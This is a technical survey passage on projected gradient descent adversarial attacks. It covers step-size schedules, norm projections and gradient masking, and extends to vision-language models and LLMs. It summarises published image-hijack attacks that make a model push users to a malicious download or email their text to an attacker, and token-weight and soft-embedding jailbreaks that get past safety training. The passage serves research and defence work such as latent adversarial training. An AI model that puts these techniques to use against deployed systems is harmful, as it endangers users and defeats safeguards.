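*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) shows that PGD can be weaker than the one-step method when its steps are too small. An earlier version of the work had reported that PGD was the weaker attack on classifiers that detect network attacks from tables of measurements. In a new test with different step sizes, PGD grew stronger as α increased from 0.01, and it overtook the one-step attack at 0.05 and above. The paper attributes the effect to the way such tables are scaled, but the arithmetic would apply to images too, since ten steps of 0.01 cover at most a third of a budget of 0.30. The paper recommends a step of ε/T,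 the budget divided by the number of steps. This is only just large enough, because a value that starts in the middle of its allowed range reaches the edge only if its gradient never changes sign.

Once the steps together can cover enough distance, extra steps often achieve very little against a classifier. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that PGD needed a median of three steps to fool an undefended ImageNet classifier, with ε = 4/255 and steps of ε/4. At that point no colour value has reached the edge of the box. They also gave PGD up to 1,000 steps per image against 12 adversarially trained networks. When an attack succeeded, it again took a median of two or three steps, so almost all of the computation went into images on which the attack failed.

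On many of these images, PGD was repeating itself, as it did when it alternated between two images in the two-pixel example. This happens in large networks too, because plain PGD uses no randomness after its start and no memory, so if it returns to an earlier perturbation, it must repeat everything that followed. Doldo and colleagues stopped the attack as soon as a perturbation recurred. The measured accuracy stayed exactly the same, while the number of steps fell by about 90% on four of five ImageNet networks and by 42% on the fifth. On two networks for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, cycles hardly ever formed within 1,000 steps, and the number of steps fell by less than 2%.

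Extra steps are more useful against an encoder than against a classifier, because the distance to a target representation can keep falling, while an attack on a classifier can stop once the label flips. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) attacked the image encoder of vision-language models with 1,701 steps of one level each and a budget of 16 levels. It used that number because more steps added little to the success rate and a lot to the computing time. The number isn't a general requirement, but it suggests that three steps, or even 20, may be far too few for this kind of attack.

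The number of steps also matters when researchers compare perturbation budgets (values of ε). *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) uses PGD to push an encoder's output away from its original value at five levels of severity. The mildest has ε = 1/255 and 100 steps of 0.2/255; the most severe has ε = 8/255 and 500 steps of 1.2/255. If the attack does more damage at the most severe level, part of the increase may come from the longer search. *SoundBreak* (2026), which attacks models through their audio input, handles this better by running the attack at each budget until the loss has failed to improve for ten rounds in a row, so the search doesn't stop while the loss is still improving. Repeating the whole test with a longer search is a check that takes less compute. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) does this for a proposed defence of CLIP, with 10 and then 100 steps at each of four budgets,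 to make sure that the defence doesn't work only against a weak search.

### Steps that shrink

Fixed steps long enough to cross the box tend to overshoot the best point. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Attention Hijacking* when they tried to make vision-language models give a chosen answer. The loss fell steadily at first, then fluctuated so much that the attack alternated between success and failure.

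The best-known remedy is Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed so that the user has to choose only the number of steps. It starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to carry any colour value from one edge of its interval to the other. At fixed checkpoints, it decides whether to halve the step. With T = 100 these fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the search has a long time to explore and adjusts more often toward the end. For an attack that minimises a distance, Auto-PGD halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

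- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint reduced the loss;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the lowest loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, Auto-PGD resumes the search from the best image so far. It also uses momentum, combining 75% of the new projected step with 25% of the previous change to the image in each update. That previous change is the difference between two already projected images, so the method avoids the mismatch between clipping and stored updates that Carlini and Wagner warned about.

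The first two-pixel target, (1.7, 0.1), shows why halving the step size works. With steps of 0.04, plain PGD got no closer than the image (0.58, 0.50), where the loss was 0.0020. One step of 0.02 from that image gives (0.60, 0.52), with a loss of 0.0008. Another step of 0.02 would return to (0.58, 0.50), so the step size is halved again. Two steps of 0.01 then go through (0.59, 0.51) to (0.60, 0.50), whose representation matches the target exactly.

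The gains on real classifiers were smaller. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of fixed-step PGD, with and without momentum, on 43 networks. With the usual classification loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. But the best fixed setting, momentum with steps of ε/4, reduced average accuracy to 54.84%, and Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00%. An attacker who already has a good step size gains less than one percentage point on average. The main benefit is that Auto-PGD removes the need to search for a step size, since fixed-step runs of 1,000 steps levelled off at worse values than Auto-PGD whatever their step size.

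Doldo and colleagues dispute even this advantage. In their tests on seven CIFAR networks, fixed-step PGD did better than Auto-PGD on five, by between 7 and 12 points on four of these. On the remaining three of the seven, the two methods were within about a point of each other. The result for one of the four networks with a large gap, a CIFAR-10 network by Carmon and colleagues, casts doubt on the comparison. Doldo and colleagues report that Auto-PGD left it with an accuracy of 69.35% after five runs of 100 steps, but Croce and Hein had brought the same network down to 61.74% with the same loss, the same ε and a single run of 100 steps. Five runs should not do nearly eight points worse than one, so something in the later set-up probably differed.

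Several recent papers instead shrink the steps on a fixed schedule. Wang and colleagues multiply the step size by a constant γ < 1 each time, $\alpha_t=\alpha_0\gamma^t$. The total distance can then never exceed $\alpha_0/(1-\gamma)$, so the attacker must make this limit larger than 2ε. *AdvAD* (2025) tried PGD with shrinking steps to make the perturbation harder to see. With the smallest starting step size it tried, the attack failed on every model, probably because the total distance was too short. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) divides the step size by $\sqrt t$, which shrinks it slowly enough that the total distance can grow without limit. It also scales each colour value's step by that value's past gradients, so some values may move much further than others in one step, and the attack needs projection.

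Shrinking the step size has some theoretical support. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) shows that sign-based gradient attacks may never converge, and that a version with shrinking steps comes within a gap proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ of the best value after $T$ steps, so halving the gap takes four times as many steps. Such guarantees usually assume a convex loss, which has no separate local minima, but the loss for a deep encoder is not convex.

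The choice of loss can matter more than the step-size schedule. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) kept Auto-PGD's steps but replaced its loss with one that changes in stages, which raised the average success rate by two to three points. For an encoder, the choice of loss is between squared distance, cosine distance and a sum over patches.

### Projection sets for other norms

The discussion so far has used the ℓ∞ box. Using another norm changes the best step, the projection and the reach. Let $v$ be the perturbation after a step, before projection.

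| Norm | Best step of size α | Projection of $v$ | Reach along $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | every value by α, against the sign of its gradient | clip each $v_i$ to between −ε and ε | $\epsilon\lVert J^{\top}u\rVert_1$ |
| ℓ2 | $-\alpha\, g/\lVert g\rVert_2$ | multiply $v$ by $\min(1,\ \epsilon/\lVert v\rVert_2)$ | $\epsilon\lVert J^{\top}u\rVert_2$ |
| ℓ1 | only the value with the largest gradient, by α | move each $v_i$ toward 0 by λ, stopping at 0 | $\epsilon\max_i\lvert (J^{\top}u)_i\rvert$ |

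In the ℓ1 projection, λ is zero if $v$ is already within the budget. Otherwise, λ is the number that makes the absolute values of the remaining changes add up to ε, and you can find it by sorting the absolute values of the entries of $v$.

A perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of ε can have an ℓ2 norm of up to $\epsilon\sqrt n$, where n is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74, while the usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5. If the gradient's entries are normally distributed, the ℓ∞ attacker can move the representation about 2.8 times as far. But the ℓ2 attacker can change a single colour value by about 128 levels, while the ℓ∞ budget limits each value to a change of 8. Neither set contains the other, and a success rate under one norm does not predict the rate under the other.

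Adding the pixel range makes projection harder. For the ℓ∞ box, clipping twice gives the nearest permitted point. For ℓ1 it does not, as Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, showed. If $m_i$ is the room that colour value $i$ has before it hits 0 or 1, the correct formula is

$$p_i=\mathrm{sign}(v_i)\,\min\big(m_i,\ \max(|v_i|-\lambda,\,0)\big),$$

with λ again zero or just large enough to bring the total down to ε. Suppose the original values are (0.9, 0.5, 0.5), the proposed changes are (0.5, 0.3, −0.1), and the ℓ1 budget is 0.5. Projecting onto the ℓ1 budget first gives (0.35, 0.15, 0). The first value only has room for 0.1, so clipping then leaves (0.1, 0.15, 0), which uses half the budget. The exact projection is (0.1, 0.3, −0.1), which uses all of it. Earlier ℓ1 attacks had projected in two stages and could not get to parts of the permitted set. In the tests of Croce and Hein, the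 exact version made nearly all of these attacks stronger.

The pixel range also changes the best ℓ1 step. Each value can change by at most 1, so using a full budget of 12 requires changing at least 12 values, and Croce and Hein calculated an average of more than 24 for random images. Even changing 24 values per step is slow for an image with 3,072 values. Their ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD starts by changing a fifth of all the values at a time and later changes fewer.

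An ℓ2 attack has a similar problem, since shrinking $v$ and then clipping it can leave part of the budget unused. Clipping before shrinking avoids this in most cases, because shrinking moves every value back toward the original and so keeps it in range. A worse mistake is to clip to the pixel range only once, after the last step. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* does this in its published algorithm. The encoder may then receive colour values below 0 or above 1 during the search, and the final clipping removes changes the attack relied on. This could matter a great deal in a picture with large black or white areas.

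Some researchers deliberately combine limits. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) adds a cap on how far any one value may move to the usual $\ell_1$ budget, and projects onto both at once. In the formula above, this replaces $m_i$ with the cap wherever the cap is smaller. The paper's comparison of capped and uncapped SLIDE attacks needs care because the uncapped runs use the original software's projection, which Croce and Hein found to be inexact, while the capped runs use an exact one. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) limits the perturbation both locally and over the whole image, and projects onto the combined set after every update.

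The Frank–Wolfe method avoids projection altogether. It finds the permitted point $s$ that would minimize the loss if the loss were linear, then moves the image part of the way toward $s$. For ℓ∞, $s$ is the corner $x-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$. Any point between two permitted images is also permitted under these norms, so the search never leaves the set. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) reports that newer variants improve on the basic method, most of all under ℓ1, where projection is most awkward.

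### Patches and shared perturbations

An attacker who puts a sticker on an object, or edits one corner of a picture, can change only the pixels in that patch. The projection restores every pixel outside the patch to its original value and clips those inside to between 0 and 1. There is no ε, so the changes can be very visible. To first order, the reach is the sum over the patch of the size of each entry of $J^{\top}u$ times how far its colour value can move. On a mid-grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, each value can move by 0.5, about 16 times as far as a budget of 8/255 allows. If the gradients are about equally large everywhere, a patch covering a sixteenth of the picture, or 56 by 56 pixels, matches the reach of that budget over the whole image. The linear approximation is poor for changes this large, though, and an encoder may depend much more on some parts of the picture than on others.

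An attacker may also want one perturbation that works on many images, for example to add it to every frame of a video without computing anything new. For $M$ images, the loss is the average distance

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\|E(x_m+\delta)-z^{*}\|_2^2,$$

and each step uses the average of the $M$ gradients. Projection clips δ itself to between −ε and ε. The pixel range causes trouble here, because a value that is black in one image and white in another leaves no room for any shared change. The usual solution is to add δ to each image and clip the results separately.

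A shared perturbation has less reach than a separate one for each image. Averaged over the images, the representation can move along $u$ by at most

$$\epsilon\,\Big\|\frac1M\sum_{m}J_m^{\top}u\Big\|_1 ,$$

where $J_m$ is the Jacobian at image $m$. If the gradients of different images had nothing in common, they would mostly cancel, and the reach would fall by a factor of $\sqrt M$, so that 100 images would leave a tenth of it. If they were all the same, sharing would cost nothing. Successful shared perturbations are therefore evidence that an encoder responds to some patterns in much the same way whatever the picture shows.

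### When the gradient misleads the search

More steps and better step-size schedules help only if the model's gradients lead toward harmful perturbations. In gradient masking, such perturbations exist within the budget, but the gradients do not lead to them.

PGD can miss perturbations that would fool a network, as happened when Mądry and colleagues tested an MNIST network they had trained against ℓ∞ attacks. With ℓ2 budgets as large as 4.5, PGD found almost no adversarial examples. An early version of the paper took this as a sign that the network had "significant resistance" to ℓ2 perturbations as well. But changes of that size can make a person read a digit differently, so no network should withstand them. The revised version reports that a second attack, which uses the network's decisions instead of gradients, found the network to be far more fragile. The probable cause is the first layer,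 which had learned to compare each pixel with a threshold. When a pixel is well away from the threshold, a small change to it has no effect, so the gradient is zero even though a larger change would matter.

The problem turned out to be widespread. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on gradients that were useless to an attacker. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. They distinguish three causes, each with its own remedy:

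- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for instance because the defence rounds the pixels first. The attacker runs the real computation forward but replaces the offending part with a smooth approximation in the backward pass.
- Stochastic gradients vary from one run to the next because the defence makes random changes to the image. The attacker averages the gradient over many such changes.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables so that the gradient does not have to pass through the whole chain.

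Masking can also come from the loss. When a classifier is extremely confident, its classification loss is so flat that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and the sign of zero is still zero. Croce and Hein found that a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues kept 79.67% accuracy against Auto-PGD with this loss, but 41.16% with a different one. Squared distance to a target representation does not flatten out like this, since its gradient is proportional to the remaining error. The gradient can still vanish if the encoder has flat regions, as the MNIST network did.

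Small gradients can make an attack slow without stopping it. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) derives a limit on how much PGD can change the loss in a given number of steps. If each step has an ℓ2 length of at most α, and a constant $L$ bounds how quickly the gradient changes, then $T$ steps change the loss in the attacker's favour by at most

$$\alpha\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|g_t\|_2+\frac{TL\alpha^2}{2}.$$

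A model with small gradients may therefore hold out for 20 steps and give way after 2,000.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a search is failing: one-step attacks do better than repeated ones, attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them, attacks with no limit on the perturbation still sometimes fail, random sampling finds harmful inputs that PGD missed, and a larger budget does not raise the success rate. These signs do not identify the cause. For example, the first appeared in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* because the steps were too short. The absence of all five does not prove that the gradients are sound either. Athalye and colleagues said that the list might not cover every case, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises later researchers for treating it as conclusive, particularly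 when testing defences that add random noise inside the network.

An attack with a guide image allows a stricter version of the third check. With ε = 1, the projection set contains every valid image, including the guide, so the smallest possible distance to the target is zero. If PGD still stops far from the target, the search is the cause. At the usual values of ε, nobody knows the smallest distance, but it cannot grow as ε grows, because each larger box contains the smaller ones. An attacker who gets a worse result at 8/255 than at 4/255 can restart from the image found at 4/255. Success at ε = 1 is weaker evidence than failure, because the gradients near the original image may be much less useful than those further away.

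## The same algorithm aimed at labels, text and internal activations

Every PGD attack repeats the same loop of gradient, step and projection. Attacks differ in what they change, what loss they optimize, and what set they project onto. The table compares these choices for the attack on an encoder, in the first row, and for attacks with other aims. "The box" is the set of images allowed by ε and the pixel range. In the rows on language models, a token is a word or part of a word, and a token embedding is the vector the model looks up for it.

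| Aim | What the attacker changes | What the loss rewards | Projection set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A target representation | colour values | a small distance to the target | the box |
| Any wrong label | colour values | a low probability for the right label | the box |
| A chosen label | colour values | a high probability for that label | the box |
| A chosen sentence about an image | colour values | a high probability for each token of the sentence | the box, or a patch |
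| A prompt that gets a chosen reply | weights over the vocabulary | a high probability for the reply | weights that add up to 1, mostly on a few tokens |
| A chosen reply, using extra vectors | embeddings added to the prompt | a high probability for the reply | none |
| A chosen reply to unchanged text | the prompt's own embeddings | a high probability for the reply | a box around the original embeddings |
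| Practice attacks for training a model | hidden activations | a high probability for a harmful reply | an ℓ2 limit at each attacked layer |
| A wrong label, using an image generator | the generator's latent code | a low probability for the right label | none, but the loss penalises large pixel changes |

The two attacks without a projection set are not PGD in the strict sense, but they otherwise follow the same procedure.

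### Labels

A classifier computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities $p$. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. An untargeted attack increases this loss, while a targeted attack replaces $y$ with the attacker's chosen label $t$ and decreases $-\log p_t$.

The gradient has the same form as for an encoder. If $J$ contains the slopes of the scores with respect to the colour values, and $e_y$ is a vector with 1 at label $y$ and 0 elsewhere, then

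$$\nabla_x(-\log p_y)=J^{\top}(p-e_y).$$

The vector $p-e_y$ replaces the remaining error $r$. Suppose a classifier gives three labels the probabilities (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), and the first is correct. An untargeted attack pushes the scores in the direction (−0.10, 0.08, 0.02), with four times as much weight on the second label as on the third. Such attacks therefore tend to end at a wrong label that already had a relatively high probability, such as another breed of sled dog, a mistake Kurakin and colleagues considered uninteresting. An attack aimed at the third label pushes in the direction (−0.90, −0.08, 0.98), which mainly lowers the first label's score and raises the third's.

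Many representations lead to the same label, so an attacker who changes an image's label learns little about what other software would do with the image.

### A chosen sentence

A vision-language model writes one token at a time, and at each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. An attacker who wants the sentence $y_1,\dots,y_K$ can treat it as $K$ classification problems in a row and minimise

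$$-\sum_c\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(y_k\mid x',c,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}),$$

where $x'$ is the perturbed image and $c$ is the user's instruction. Adding up the loss over many instructions helps the image work whatever the user asks. The loss depends on the language model's output, so the attacker needs white-box access to the whole system, not just the encoder.

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) carried out this attack on LLaVA, which connects CLIP to a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They made the images using instructions from a set of 52,000 and tested each image on 1,000 others. The chosen sentence told the user to download a guide from a malicious website, and an attack counted as a success only if the model's answer matched the sentence exactly. The attack succeeded 94% of the time at ε = 4/255 and 99% of the time at 8/255, but never at 2/255. A 60-by-60-pixel patch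 in a fixed position, covering about 7% of the picture, succeeded 95% of the time. A patch that could appear anywhere had to cover about half the picture to do as well.

The same experiments also show how a search or a loss can go wrong. Attacks meant to make the model copy the user's text into a command that would email it to the attacker succeeded 80% of the time with a perturbation limit of 4/255, but 73% of the time at 8/255. The larger limit allows every image that the smaller one does, so the search either missed the best image or found one that had a lower loss but worked less well on new instructions. In a third test, the loss rewarded an agreeable opening ("Sure, here is ...") to a harmful request. The attack succeeded 92% of the time at 8/255 but only 64% of the time with no limit on the perturbation. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the less restricted images made the model reproduce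 the opening so exactly that it didn't go on to answer the request.

Bailey and colleagues found in informal tests that an encoder-only attack pushing an image's representation toward that of a written instruction does not work, because the gap between image and text vectors is too large. This confirmed an earlier result by another group. They instead gave the model a written instruction to believe that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome, recorded its output probabilities on many texts, and optimised an image to produce the same probabilities. With no limit on the perturbation, 85% of the model's answers to 20 questions agreed with the false claim. This fell to 40% at a limit of 32/255 and to 5%, or one question, at 8/255. A limit that easily allows an image to make the model produce one fixed sentence can therefore be far too small to change what the model treats as true.

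The images for the fixed sentence did not work on a model they were not made for. Bailey and colleagues optimised one image on two models together. That image succeeded 99.8% of the time on one and 80.6% on the other, but failed every time on a third model.

### Prompts made of real tokens

Text is harder to optimise than an image. In the same tests, replacing the image with 32 optimised text tokens produced the exact sentence only 13.5% of the time. Those tokens came from greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to shortlist replacements for a token and then tries them. PGD cannot act on tokens directly because it works by making small changes, and a token cannot change slightly the way a pixel's brightness can go from 100 to 101.

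Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, got around this by giving each position in the prompt a weight for every token in the vocabulary. The model receives the weighted mixture of the token embeddings, which can change smoothly. The weights at each position must be at least 0 and add up to 1, and the set of all such weights is the probability simplex. To project onto it, the attacker subtracts the same number ψ from every weight and replaces negative results with 0:

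$$p_i=\max(s_i-\psi,\,0).$$

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and a gradient step leaves the weights (0.7, 0.5, 0.05, −0.1). With ψ = 0.1, the projection gives (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), so only the first two tokens keep any weight.

A mixture that is 60% one token and 40% another is still not text. A second projection therefore limits how widely the weights may spread, as measured by $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, which is 0 when one token has all the weight. The mixture above has a spread of 0.48. If the limit is 0.32, moving the weights directly away from an even split gives (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0). (The published pseudocode has the test for this step the wrong way round, apparently by mistake. As printed, it would leave widely spread weights alone and spread out concentrated ones.)

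After each step, the attack picks the token with the largest weight at every position, computes the loss of the resulting prompt, and keeps the best prompt so far. This is like rounding an image to whole brightness levels, but the change is much larger. The mixture of tokens can have a low loss even when the resulting prompt does not, and Geisler and colleagues report that finding a better prompt can take many steps.

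On Vicuna, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 87% of harmful requests within 60 seconds each, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for an earlier gradient-based method. Geisler and colleagues calculated the time per request by running 25 prompts in parallel and dividing the time among them. They counted successes by looking for set phrases in the replies, which is a weak test of whether a reply is harmful. The second projection mattered less than the use of weights. Adding it lowered the average loss from 0.085 to 0.078, which is within the reported margins of error.

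*Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (2025) also optimises weights over tokens, but multiplies each weight by $\exp(-\eta g)$, where $g$ is its gradient and $\eta$ is the step size. It then rescales the weights at each position to sum to 1. Every token therefore keeps some weight, whereas the simplex projection sets most weights to exactly 0. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the weights and both projections of Geisler and colleagues but changes the loss. It also converts the chosen tokens to text and tokenises the text again, because this can produce different tokens. For example, "un" and "able" might become the single token "unable".

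### Embeddings that no text produces

An attacker who changes token embeddings directly doesn't have to choose real tokens. This makes the search easier, but the result may not correspond to anything a user could type, because text can only supply the fixed embedding of some token at each position. If a vocabulary had two tokens, with the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), no text would produce a mixture of the two, such as (0.5, 0.5), or a vector outside that range, such as (2, −1).

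Replacing each changed vector with the nearest token's embedding does not reliably turn the attack into a working text prompt. If the change is less than half the distance from the original embedding to its closest neighbor, the nearest token is still the original one, and the replacement restores the original prompt. If the change is larger, the replacement may move the vector about as far as the attack did. Rounding pixel values weakens an image attack much less, and the attacker can send the resulting file to anyone. Only someone who runs the model or controls the software that passes vectors to it can use changed embeddings.

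In *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues considered an attacker who runs the model. They appended embeddings to a harmful request and used sign steps to make an agreeable opening likely. They set no limit on the embeddings, so they needed no projection. The attack succeeded on every request for all the models they attacked this way, including two trained specifically to resist attacks. It took just over a second per request on average, compared with more than 1,300 seconds for GCG. The success rate is generous because they checked the output 20 times during each attack and counted a success if any of the 20 replies was harmful.

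They also found that replacing the optimised embeddings with the nearest real token embeddings did not give a working text attack. They succeeded indirectly by asking a Llama 2 model under attack to write prompts that would get past safety training, which produced working prompts for 43.6% of new requests. Without the attack, the model generally refused to write them.

Miljković, Gnjatović and colleagues (2026), in *An Embedding-Space Adversarial Attack against the Qwen Large Language Model*, left the text unchanged and perturbed its embeddings, using sign steps and an ℓ∞ limit ε. Their loss gives the most weight to the first tokens of the reply, because errors there usually carry into the rest. They attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a prompt that listed three maths test scores (Marko 91, Milan 88, Dusan 62) and asked who had done best. The attack changed the model's answer from Marko to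 Milan. This is their only example, and they do not report ε, so the study shows that the attack can work but not how often it works or how small the perturbation can be. They suggest that an attacker could alter the embeddings through compromised software between the user and the model. An attacker with that access could often change the prompt or the answer too, although altered embeddings would not be visible in the text.

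### Hidden activations

PGD can also be applied directly to a model's hidden activations, the vectors it computes internally. In the attack on an encoder, the attacker changes the input to move an internal vector, and can reach only vectors that some permitted input produces. An attacker who controlled the vector directly could reach a target representation without any search, by adding $z^{*}-E(x)$. PGD on activations is instead useful for finding a small change to an internal vector that would make the rest of the model produce a bad output.

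Developers can use such changes in training. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, divide a language model into an early part $f$ and a later part $g$. For a prompt $x$ and a harmful reply $\tilde y$, the attack looks for a permitted δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big),$$

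where $\mathcal{L}$ is a training loss that is small when the model favours the harmful reply. An untargeted attack would instead make the correct reply as unlikely as possible. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that it gives a harmless reply despite δ. In their tests on harmful requests, Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four layers at once, each with its own ℓ2 limit, and changed only the vectors at the prompt's positions.

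They then tested the trained models with ordinary text attacks. For Llama 3 8B, the success rate of GCG fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Training the model to refuse harmful requests, without any attacks on its activations, had already lowered GCG's success rate to 3.9%. The final model was also trained against attacks on its token embeddings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attacking hidden activations.

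In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) found that small changes to the hidden layers easily fooled image classifiers that had already undergone adversarial training. Hidden-layer values, unlike pixel brightness, have no obvious scale for limiting an attack, so they set the limit by measuring how far ordinary adversarial images moved the layer. Two more passes through the training data, with PGD on both the image and a hidden layer, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under image attacks at ε = 8/255 from 47.1% to 53.8%. Further training on attacked images alone left accuracy at 47.1%.

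They also found a small change to the hidden vector that would alter the label, then looked for an image perturbation that would produce the changed vector, and repeated the two stages. The second stage is an attack on an encoder whose target comes from the first stage rather than from a second picture. The combined attack was about as strong as PGD aimed directly at the label, leaving CIFAR-10 accuracy at 47.46%, compared with 47.41% for ten steps of PGD.

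### The latent code of an image generator

Some attacks are called "latent" because they search a space of vectors, although they only aim to make a classifier give the wrong label. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) uses the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its encoder turns the original image into a short code, and its decoder turns a code into an image. The attack changes the code so that the decoded image fools a classifier. Small changes to the code tend to change the image smoothly instead of adding fine noise, and Shaar and colleagues argue that smooth changes are more likely to fool other classifiers too.

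Projection would be awkward here because the limit of 16/255 applies to the pixels, while the attack searches among codes. Clipping the image and encoding it again would give a different code whose image might break the limit, and no simple limit on the code corresponds to a limit on the pixels. The attack therefore adds a penalty to the loss, equal to 10 times the average amount by which colour values exceed the limit. This penalty is weak, since an average excess of 4 levels adds only about 0.16 to the loss, while the classifier's cross-entropy can rise by several units.

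The reported image quality confirms that the attack exceeds the limit. It corresponds to a typical change of about 20 levels per colour value, whereas encoding and decoding the image without an attack gives a change of about 13. Shaar and colleagues tested 1,000 images on nine classifiers, using one of them, ResNet-50, as the surrogate. The attack's average success rate was 89.9% across all nine and 88.7% across the other eight. The best rival method averaged 83.4% across all nine. Exceeding the limit probably explains some of this lead. In a test with eight people, participants judged 19% of the attacked images to be originals, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered ones.

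## Experiments measured at the encoder's output

The simplest test of a representation attack leaves out the rest of the system. A researcher takes an encoder whose weights are available, alters an image within some limit, and measures how much of the original distance to the target remains:

$$\rho=\frac{\|E(x+\delta)-z^{*}\|_2}{\|E(x)-z^{*}\|_2}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the attack achieved nothing, and 0 means an exact match.

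### Feature adversaries

The idea of copying another image's representation comes from Sabour and colleagues, who called the resulting images feature adversaries. They treated the internal layers of image classifiers as encoders. Most of their tests used Caffenet, an ImageNet classifier. Its FC7 layer, just before the class scores, turns a 227-by-227-pixel image into 4,096 numbers. They optimised the images with L-BFGS-B, not PGD.

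The experiment used 100 random pairs of source and guide images and let each colour value change by up to 10 levels. Caffenet never gave an attacked image its source's label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's label, although the attack did not use labels. Attacks on five other networks produced the guide's label 97% to 100% of the time. Images made to attack one network also caused errors on the others in 54% of cases on average, but the wrong label was usually not the guide's.

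At FC7, the attack left an average of 0.32 of the plain distance with a limit of 5 levels, 0.12 with 10 and 0.05 with 25. Even with the 5-level limit, more than 0.8 of the distance remained in only 0.1% of over 20,000 pairs, though the pairs came from just 20 source images. Early layers were much harder to match. At the second convolutional layer, the attack still left 0.79 of the distance with a limit of 5 levels and 0.45 with 25.

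That early layer is probably hard to match because each of its numbers depends on only a small area of the image, so the attacker cannot combine small changes from across the image to move it. The layer also has more numbers to match (186,624) than the image has colour values to adjust (154,587), but this does not explain the difficulty, because a nearby layer with 43,264 numbers gave almost identical results.

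Distance can mislead in a space with thousands of dimensions, so Sabour and colleagues also checked which training images were nearest to each attacked image. On Caffenet, 71% of attacked images had the same three nearest neighbours as the guide, excluding the guide itself, and 95% shared at least two. Only 8% were closer to their source than two images of the source's class typically are to each other. The attacked images also fitted a simple statistical model of the region around the guide, whereas images from an attack on labels or from a single sign step toward the guide's representation fitted such a model badly. A search for unusual vectors at FC7 would therefore have found little after the full attack.

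Feature adversaries also changed which FC7 units were active more than label attacks did. Many units in Caffenet are inactive for any given picture, meaning they output zero. Of the FC7 units active for the source, the attacked image or both, 39% were active for both under a label attack and 12% under a feature adversary.

Sabour and colleagues then reconstructed attacked images from the activations of individual layers. Reconstructions from the early layers looked like the source, while those from the later layers looked like the guide. When they aimed the attack at the third convolutional layer, the reconstruction from that layer was a mixture of source and guide.

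### Linearity, random weights and failures

Goodfellow and colleagues had explained attacks on labels by saying that networks are too linear. To test whether this also explains feature adversaries, Sabour and colleagues replaced the encoder with its linear approximation at the source image and solved

$$\min_\delta\ \|E(x)+J\delta-z^{*}\|_2^2$$

within the same box, where $J$ is the Jacobian at the source. The resulting images never got closer to the guide than 80% of the original distance at FC7. The attack on the real network had left 12% with a limit of 10 levels. They concluded that linearity may not explain these attacks.

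The test rules out a single linear map for the whole box. It is weaker evidence against the network being nearly linear over one small step, since PGD computes a new Jacobian at each step. An optimiser also selects the perturbation that scores best under the approximation, which can easily be one where the approximation is wrong. The result also matters for the reach formula, which relies on the same approximation.

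Later work on a larger encoder found more regular behaviour. In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) attacked the image encoder of ImageBind, a system that represents pictures, text and sound in one space. They used plain gradient descent with no projection, for 3,000 to 25,000 steps depending on the step size. When they moved in a straight line from an original image to its attacked version, the similarity to each end changed roughly linearly. They show this for one pair of images, with a perturbation so small that they multiplied it by 50 to make it visible. They also found that, per unit of movement in the image, the representation changed about 100 times as fast in the directions their attack found as in random directions. This result is compatible with the earlier one, because the encoder can respond almost linearly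 along a path that the attack found by following the real gradient and still depart from its linear approximation elsewhere.

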